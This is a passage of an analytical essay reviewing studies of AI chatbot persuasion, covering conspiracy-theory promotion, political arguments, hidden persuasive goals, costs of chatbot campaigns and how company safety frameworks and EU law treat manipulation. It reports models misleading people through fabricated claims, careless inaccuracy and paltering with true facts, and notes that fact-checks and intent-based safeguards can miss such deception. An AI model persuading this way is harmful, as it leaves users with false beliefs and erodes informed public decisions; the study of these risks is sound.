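Even when told to be accurate, GPT-4o could raise belief in a conspiracy theory by selecting and arranging accurate claims in misleading ways, which Costello and colleagues call *paltering*. A case for Ashcombe's car-tracking plot, for example, could rest on real cameras and a real private meeting.

In the quarter of promoting conversations with the highest average accuracy, belief rose by 13.4 points in the first experiment, 9.7 in the second and 8.2 in the third. The increase in the first experiment is about the same as the average for all its promoting conversations, and the increase in the second is about two points below the average. This suggests that a model doesn't need many obvious falsehoods to promote a conspiracy theory.

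These figures don't show that the false claims were useless, though, because the researchers didn't randomly assign accuracy. There is more true evidence for some theories than for others, and accuracy did vary by topic. For example, a model arguing that a pharmaceutical company hid side effects can cite real scandals, while one arguing that the moon landing was faked has less true evidence to cite. The most accurate conversations may have been persuasive because they were about the more plausible theories. A conversation with a high average can also contain one or two important fabrications. With 40 claims, two that score 0 lower the average by only about 5 points if the rest score 95.

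Still, if the 8.1-point estimate is right, about two-thirds of the effect remained in conversations where the model followed the constraint and at least began by promoting the theory. Lying would then account for at most about a third of GPT-4o's effect when arguing for a false conclusion, and for less if weaker effort explains part of the gap. This upper limit applies to a model that mostly used accurate claims even when it was free to lie. A persuader that relied more on made-up claims might lose more without them, or might have persuaded fewer people in the first place.

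### Other differences between promotion and debunking

Debunking and promotion changed belief by similar amounts on average, but debunking produced more very large drops than promotion produced very large rises. Promotion therefore presumably produced more small and moderate changes. One possible reason for the difference is that a single fact can sometimes disprove a theory, for example that a supposed conspirator was already dead at the time, whereas equally decisive evidence for a false theory usually has to be invented. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth might have an advantage in producing lasting or consequential changes of belief, but say that this needs further research.

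Participants also rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger, said it gave them more new information and found it more collaborative, but did not see it as clearly more biased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after promotion. These advantages were smaller under the truth constraint but did not disappear. Perhaps people find a model more pleasant to talk to when it takes their suspicions seriously than when it argues against them, even if they are undecided. Whatever the reason, user ratings would be a poor way to detect this kind of manipulation.

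Promotion also slightly increased people's general tendency to believe in conspiracies, as measured by a 15-item questionnaire, while debunking slightly reduced it. Debunking was less effective relative to promotion among people who scored higher on the questionnaire beforehand. Participants' prior trust in AI made no consistent difference.

A correction reversed the effect of the model's arguments for the conspiracy theory. The researchers first told participants that the model might have misled them and checked that they understood. A second model then received the whole earlier conversation, including the hidden instructions, and rebutted the false claims one by one. After talking to the second model, participants typically believed the theory less than they had at the start of the study.

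The conditions for this correction were nearly ideal. It came immediately, the participants had just learned of the deception, and the second model had the transcript of the first conversation. In everyday use, people may never find out that a chatbot misled them, and whoever tries to correct them is unlikely to have the transcript. It is also unclear how much of the reversal came from the second conversation and how much from the warning before it. Some participants may have lowered their rating simply because the researchers had made clear which answer was correct.

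The clearest advantage for truth appeared in the mock social media posts that participants wrote. Debunking improved these posts a great deal, while promotion had little effect on them. People may become more inclined to believe a theory without wanting to advocate it in public, perhaps because doing so could harm their reputation. If real posts follow the same pattern, a chatbot that promotes conspiracy theories would mainly influence the people who talk to it, while one that debunks them could also influence some of those people's friends. The mock posts are only indirect evidence for this, since participants' friends would not see them.

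### Why lies might help here but not with political issues

The truth constraint made arguments for conspiracy theories less persuasive, but the deceptive-information prompt had no measurable effect on the persuasiveness of arguments for political policies. Lies may help mainly when a persuader has few good arguments that are true, which would explain both results. Neither study tested this explanation, because neither varied how many such arguments were available.

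Suppose a persuader has time for *n* arguments, and *s* good true ones exist for its conclusion. If a made-up argument is as convincing as a true one, permission to lie adds

max(0, *n* − *s*)

convincing arguments. With time for 20 arguments and 30 good true ones about a housing policy, lying adds nothing. With only 12 good true ones for a conspiracy theory, lying adds eight. What counts is how many true facts *support the conclusion*. Even a truth-constrained model can recite any number of accurate facts about the moon landing, but most of them make it harder to believe that the landing was faked.

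The debunking results fit this explanation. Most of the theories were false, so a model arguing against them should have had plenty of true material. The mean rating of debunking claims rose from 79 in the first experiment to 91 in the third, and debunking did not become detectably less effective. This suggests that falsehoods added little persuasive power when the conclusion was true. However, the confidence intervals are wide enough to include a loss of about three points, and the two experiments used different versions of GPT-4o.

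Alternatively, the instruction to make things up may have changed little because the political models already made many inaccurate claims under the information prompt, possibly by filling gaps in their knowledge with plausible inventions. If so, false claims could have been persuading people about politics all along, and the experiment would not have detected this because both groups received so many of them.

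Researchers could test the two explanations by adding a truth constraint to the information prompt in political conversations, using the same policy issues and a control group. The constraint should reduce persuasion only slightly if true arguments are plentiful, but by a lot if inaccurate claims accounted for much of the persuasion.

A more direct test would vary the supply of true arguments. Researchers could choose obscure false claims that participants know nothing about, and give the model either three or twenty true facts that seem to support each claim. They would then randomly either limit the model to those facts or also allow it to make things up. If the supply explanation is right, permission to lie should increase persuasion much more when the model has three facts than when it has twenty. Using the same false claims throughout would prevent differences between topics from producing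 this result, and using a model that rarely refuses would reduce the problem of weaker effort.

Such a study would have to be large. Suppose lying adds 4 points with the short file and nothing with the long one. In the third conspiracy experiment, the average change in each group had a standard error of about 1.1 points. Comparing the effect of lying between the two files involves four groups, so with groups of the same size, the standard error of the comparison would be about 1.1 × √4 = 2.2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point difference, the study would need groups about 2.4 times as large as that experiment's.

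## What the results imply for manipulation by AI

A chatbot can leave someone with a false belief in at least three ways, and a safeguard against one may not work against another. Suppose three groups in Ashcombe set up chatbots to argue for the 20 mph limit. One group tells its model to invent studies. Another asks only for the most convincing case, with plenty of facts, and doesn't notice when the model writes that injuries fell by 40% when they fell by 14%. A third has its model write that road deaths halved, and leave out that they fell from two to one. These cases are called here *ordered lies*, *careless persuasion* and, in Costello and colleagues' term, *paltering*.

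### Ordered lies

In the political experiments, ordering a model to lie did not measurably increase its persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to make information up where that would persuade better, and its persuasive effect was 0.73 percentage points lower than under the ordinary information prompt (*p* = 0.157). The implied 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.7 to +0.3 points, so the instruction probably added a third of a point at most. But it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, so the result is good evidence about what an operator gains by giving this order and weaker evidence about how persuasive lies can be.

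Lies probably help more when the conclusion is false, as the effect of the truth constraint in the conspiracy experiments suggests. People promoting something untrue therefore have the most reason to ask a model to lie, and a model can often recognise such a request and refuse it. Whether it refuses depends on the developer. Kowal and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with extreme requests that recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic almost always refused.

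A model's refusal doesn't stop a persuader who can switch to a model that doesn't refuse. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with little computing power could train small open models to persuade, and avoid the safeguards on commercial ones. A truth constraint can be avoided too, because an operator who wants a model to lie won't add one. A developer can impose the constraint on a service it runs, but not on a model that a customer has downloaded.

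The remaining option is to check and correct claims after the fact. The correction in the conspiracy experiments relied on a full transcript, which a newspaper or an electoral authority would normally lack. When a campaign lies in a television advert, its opponents can see the advert and respond, but they can't see a private chat. If campaigns had to keep transcripts for inspection, outsiders could check them, but the people who took part would lose some privacy.

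### Careless persuasion

An operator who only wants to persuade doesn't need to think about truth. In *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots*, a summary of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments for the publisher of *Science*, Beckwith writes that optimising a model for influence "may inadvertently degrade accuracy". This can reduce accuracy more than an order to lie does. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5 was 56% accurate under the information prompt, which doesn't mention deception, while the Llama model with permission to fabricate was roughly 72% accurate.

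A safeguard that looks only for intent to deceive would therefore flag the more accurate of the two and miss GPT-4.5, whose instructions contain no order to lie. Training a model to refuse deceptive requests wouldn't help either, because "persuade people to support this policy, using facts and evidence" is an ordinary request that a charity or a health service might make. The operator may believe that the chatbot is telling the truth, since a campaign normally measures whether people changed their minds, not whether the claims were correct.

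Checking each claim before it reaches the user works without any evidence of intent. It may also cost the persuader fairly little. Across the different prompts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional claim went with about 0.30 pp more persuasion. Once they controlled for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that conversations with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive. Taken at face value, this means that a false claim persuades about as well as a true one. The most persuasive conversations contained roughly 6.8 false claims and had an effect of 15.9 pp. Deleting the false claims would then cost

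6.8 × 0.30 ≈ 2.0 pp

or about an eighth of the effect, and replacing them with true claims would cost nothing. The estimate is rough because the 0.30 comes from comparing whole prompts, and the prompts differ in more than the number of claims.

Telling a model to be accurate takes fewer resources than running a checking system, and it suits an operator who does not want to mislead. But the instruction can only remove errors that the model can recognise. If a model has run out of well-known facts and produces a plausible figure for an obscure one, the instruction may not change the figure, although a check against outside sources might.

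### Misleading with true facts

A model that palters deceives with true statements, so every claim it makes can pass a fact-check. A safeguard that checks only for false claims will miss this deception, and might even help it if the model can say that a checker confirmed every statement.

There is already some evidence that paltering works. When GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories under the truth constraint, it kept about two-thirds of its effect on belief in them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test that bears on the same question, with nine experiments run at Google DeepMind on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third read cards that favoured one side, and the rest talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal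 of moving them towards one option.

The researchers told the model either to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, or to pursue the same kind of goal without inventing misinformation or deceiving the participant. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic under the first set of instructions and 8.8% under the second.

Despite this difference in tactics, the two versions had mostly similar results. On public policy, both changed beliefs and willingness to sign a petition more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. On investments, the openly manipulative version did better on one of the measures, strengthening views that people already held. The exception was health, where only the manipulative version got more people to switch their preference than the cards did, and the version with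 the rule against deception was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference.

So a model with a hidden goal can influence people, at least on policy and money, without being told to manipulate them. This doesn't quite prove that true statements persuaded them, because Akbulut and colleagues didn't check the accuracy of what the model wrote, and some of its claims may have been false despite the rule. The lack of a significant difference between the two versions also doesn't show that they were equally effective.

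Most disclosure rules would reveal that the speaker is an AI but not that it has a hidden goal, though disclosing the goal is the obvious remedy. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tested the effect of disclosing that the speaker is an AI. They randomly assigned a chatbot to present itself as a human or as an AI while it argued for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants. The estimated difference in persuasion was 0.00 points on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.033, compared with a total effect of 0.363 points. This rules out the AI label reducing the effect by more than about a fifth.

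A label that reads "this chatbot has instructions to win your support for the speed limit" might do more, since it gives people a reason to ask what the model has left out. Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to hide this goal. But even a warned reader can't guess the missing facts, so another source has to supply them, such as an opposing chatbot or a model instructed to give the best evidence on both sides. Developers could test for the problem before release by asking people factual questions after the conversation, like the one in the example about how many deaths the Ashcombe limit prevented.

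### Getting people to talk to a chatbot

The researchers measured all of these effects in people they had paid to have the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants stayed longer on average than their fee required, which suggests that they were interested once they had started, but doesn't show that people would start such a conversation without being paid.

Chen and colleagues estimated what it would cost to get people into such a conversation. They first compared chatbots using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with campaign videos in two survey experiments. In the first, the chatbot was about as persuasive as a three-minute video of a teacher. In the second, it was no more persuasive than real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds. The researchers then paid for adverts on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat, and used the results to calculate the cost of each additional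 supporter:

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advert that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chat, after an advert | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chat, after an advert offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chat with paid survey participants | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper, but this depends on a very uneven assumption. The video also had a lasting effect of about 5 points in the survey. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of that would survive outside a survey, where nobody tells viewers to pay attention, and used the lowest answer, 1%. They applied no discount at all to the chatbot. If *d* is the share of the video's effect that survives, then

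cost per persuaded voter = $0.05 / (0.05 × *d*) = $1 / *d*

The median expert's answer was 14%, which puts the video's cost at about $7, a seventh of the cheapest chatbot's. The video is cheaper than every chatbot when *d* is above roughly 2%.

Scale is a further problem. Of 8,253 people who saw the advert offering a dollar, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, showing the advert to 130 million Americans would produce 1.1 million conversations and about 57,000 votes, or 0.04% of the people reached. That could decide a very close election, as could many other things that campaigns do.

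These figures may understate what a better chatbot could achieve. Chen and colleagues based their instructions on door-to-door canvassing, which involves a lot of listening and rapport-building, and the typical chatbot wrote fewer than 300 words. In the UK experiments, a similar canvassing prompt did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. A chatbot with the information prompt might have beaten the adverts.

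The costs also apply only to an outsider who has to recruit an audience. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six of the leading chatbots together had 121 million daily users in March 2025. A company that runs one of them, or someone who could secretly change its instructions, would not need to buy adverts, because users would already be coming to it with questions, some of them about politics.

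### What lasts, and what people hear from the other side

Much of the effect fades within weeks. In the UK experiments, 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, support for the tuition policy was about 13 percentage points higher than in the control group immediately after the treatment and about 5 points higher five weeks later, so 38% of the effect remained. On an average of three immigration questions, 57% of the chatbot's effect remained. The video's effect faded at the same rate, so the effect of conversation with an AI doesn't seem unusually durable.

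A campaign can partly avoid this decay by holding its conversations in the last week before a vote. Both teams measured how long changes in opinion lasted, but neither measured how long false beliefs lasted. Someone may return to their old view of the speed limit and still believe the false claim that injuries fell by 40%.

In most of the experiments, people also heard from only one persuader. In a real campaign, a person who talks to one side's chatbot may later see the other side's adverts or talk to its chatbot. If someone has one of the most persuasive conversations with each side and the effects cancel out exactly, there is no net persuasion, but the person has read about 14 false claims instead of 7. Competition between campaigns can therefore keep persuasion from changing the result of a vote and still leave voters misinformed.

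### Whether people check

Most of the experiments also made it hard for participants to check claims. Liu and colleagues banned web searches, and Akbulut and colleagues didn't let participants leave the browser window. An experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar gives some idea of what happens when checking is easy. McVerry (2026) describes it for Penn State in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*.

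The researchers told 477 people that they were testing a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and received a false answer, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The assistant's style was either more or less conversational. Some people saw a small icon warning that the answer might be wrong, some had an optional button to verify it, some had to press the button before continuing, and some had no way to verify it.

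People found the false answer more credible when the assistant was more conversational. The warning icon alone made no difference to their trust. Trust fell only among those who pressed a button to check, and nearly half did so when it was optional. Some of those who chose to check may already have been sceptical, which would exaggerate the effect of checking. This problem doesn't arise in the group where everyone had to press the button.

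Nearly half is encouraging, but these people had one startling answer to check and a button that led straight to the evidence. A persuasive political conversation can contain 22 claims, of which 7 are false and few are as odd as the one about ginger. Suppose half of users check two claims each, picked at random. The chance that at least one of the two is false is

1 − (15/22 × 14/21) ≈ 55%

so only about a quarter of all users would find an error. Those who did might then trust the chatbot less, as people did in the quiz experiment after catching Claude in a lie.

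### The sceptical and the worried case

Felix Simon of the Reuters Institute and his colleague Sacha Altay think that fears about AI and elections go well beyond the evidence. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), they point out that the large effects many people predicted for the 2024 elections did not appear, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon replies to Hackenburg and colleagues' study. He accepts that chatbots can persuade, and that accuracy seems to matter little beyond a certain point. But he argues that political views are hard to shift, that messages compete for scarce attention, and that people will learn to discount chatbots they dislike, as they already do with newspapers and politicians.

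A May 2026 preprint, *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, extends this argument to the whole online information ecosystem. It predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news and that AI will mostly reinforce their existing habits.

The record of 2024 is real but limited evidence, because the most persuasive models in the UK experiments came out in 2025 and people have since become more used to asking chatbots for information. The argument about discounting is still a prediction. In the adviser experiments, people trusted the models from the start and became more suspicious only when someone told them about the errors.

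Simon worries more about trust. If governments, parties and the news media use AI carelessly, people may think that these institutions are getting worse, or that elections are no longer fair, even if AI has hardly affected any votes. Exaggerated warnings about manipulation could presumably add to this distrust, so researchers have reason to be careful in describing a 10-point shift in a survey.

Argyle (2025) argues that AI persuasion is a cause for concern in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary published with the UK study. But she calls AI a "very good, but likely not superhuman" persuader on the average political issue, and notes that the average effect of a political campaign in the US is often zero. She also discusses a companion study by Lin and colleagues, in which chatbots argued about candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. Opinions of candidates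 moved several points less than opinions on issues, and the effect was smallest in the United States, where views are highly polarised.

Argyle is concerned about the quality of the information. Democratic decisions get part of their legitimacy from people weighing reliable evidence for different positions. She argues that this legitimacy suffers if voters base their decisions on fabricated facts, especially if the fabrications favour one side. In all three countries, Lin and colleagues found more misinformation when models argued for right-wing candidates and positions. They used a language model to rate the claims, much as Hackenburg and colleagues did, so some of this gap could come from the rating model relying on left-leaning sources.

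Hackenburg and colleagues also worry that a company or government with private access to training methods like those that made the newer GPT-4o more persuasive could have an advantage that its rivals couldn't copy or even detect. They suggest that AI might come to exceed the best human persuaders because it can produce relevant information almost instantly. But they share some of the sceptics' doubts. They describe attention as perhaps the most important limit on persuasion, and think there may be a ceiling on how far people can be persuaded.

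The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they mostly address different harms. The sceptics have the better evidence on whether chatbots will soon swing many elections, since the 0.9% response to Chen and colleagues' advert suggests that any outside campaign would be severely limited. That low response matters much less for the harm Argyle describes. People who already use chatbots to learn about politics can pick up false claims without changing their vote, and without anyone running a campaign.

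### How companies and the law treat the risk

Companies mostly treat manipulation as a question of how far a model can change minds. Google DeepMind (2025) added manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, with a "critical capability level" for models with powerful manipulative capabilities. A model that reaches such a level could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) calls this level exploratory and says it covers systematic changes to beliefs and behaviour that could lead to severe harm.

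The critical level for manipulation remains in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026. That version introduced lower "tracked" levels for some other dangers, including chemical and biological weapons, but none for manipulation. A model that is moderately persuasive and often wrong therefore wouldn't trigger any safeguards under this part of the framework. Even when a model reaches the critical level, the company can consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, because its own release would then add less risk. This could matter a lot for manipulation, since researchers have already made a small open model as persuasive as GPT-4o.

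Google DeepMind's framework covers harmful outcomes, as the company explained in its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. Akbulut and colleagues' experiments are the published version of the evaluation behind it. They measure persuasive effect, including whether people would give up part of a bonus, and count eight manipulative tactics, but they don't measure accuracy. None of the tactics is the use of false statistics or invented studies, so a chatbot could get half its facts wrong in a calm and friendly tone without using any of them.

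King's definitions leave the same gap. She defines harmful manipulation as exploiting emotional and cognitive weaknesses, and beneficial persuasion as using facts and evidence to help people choose in their own interest. Careless persuasion looks like beneficial persuasion because it uses what appear to be facts and evidence. A better evaluation would report both the persuasive effect and the share of accurate claims, as Hackenburg and colleagues did.

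Chen and colleagues note that OpenAI rated its o1 model "medium" for persuasion in 2024, based mainly on how persuasive people *thought* its messages were. They object that such impressions rarely match actual changes in attitude. The rating therefore measured neither accuracy nor persuasive effect in the sense used here. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories its safety framework tracks, so a rise in a model's persuasiveness would no longer trigger safeguards under that framework. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) does include harmful manipulation among the dangerous capabilities the company assesses, alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

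Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative and deceptive techniques. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only where these techniques cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. They also read the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI as defining harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Neither the ban nor the code's definition sets a minimum accuracy or a maximum persuasive effect.

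A rule based on outcomes can in principle cover harm that nobody can trace to an order to lie, but the harm is difficult to prove. A false belief about road deaths, or a shift of a few points in support for a speed limit, would be hard to present as significant harm to any one person, even if a chatbot had caused it in a million people. Researchers can't settle the matter by experiment before a model's release either, because it would be unethical to cause participants real harm, as Akbulut and colleagues note. They measure small changes in belief and behaviour instead, and regulators then have to judge how much harm those changes would add up to outside the laboratory.
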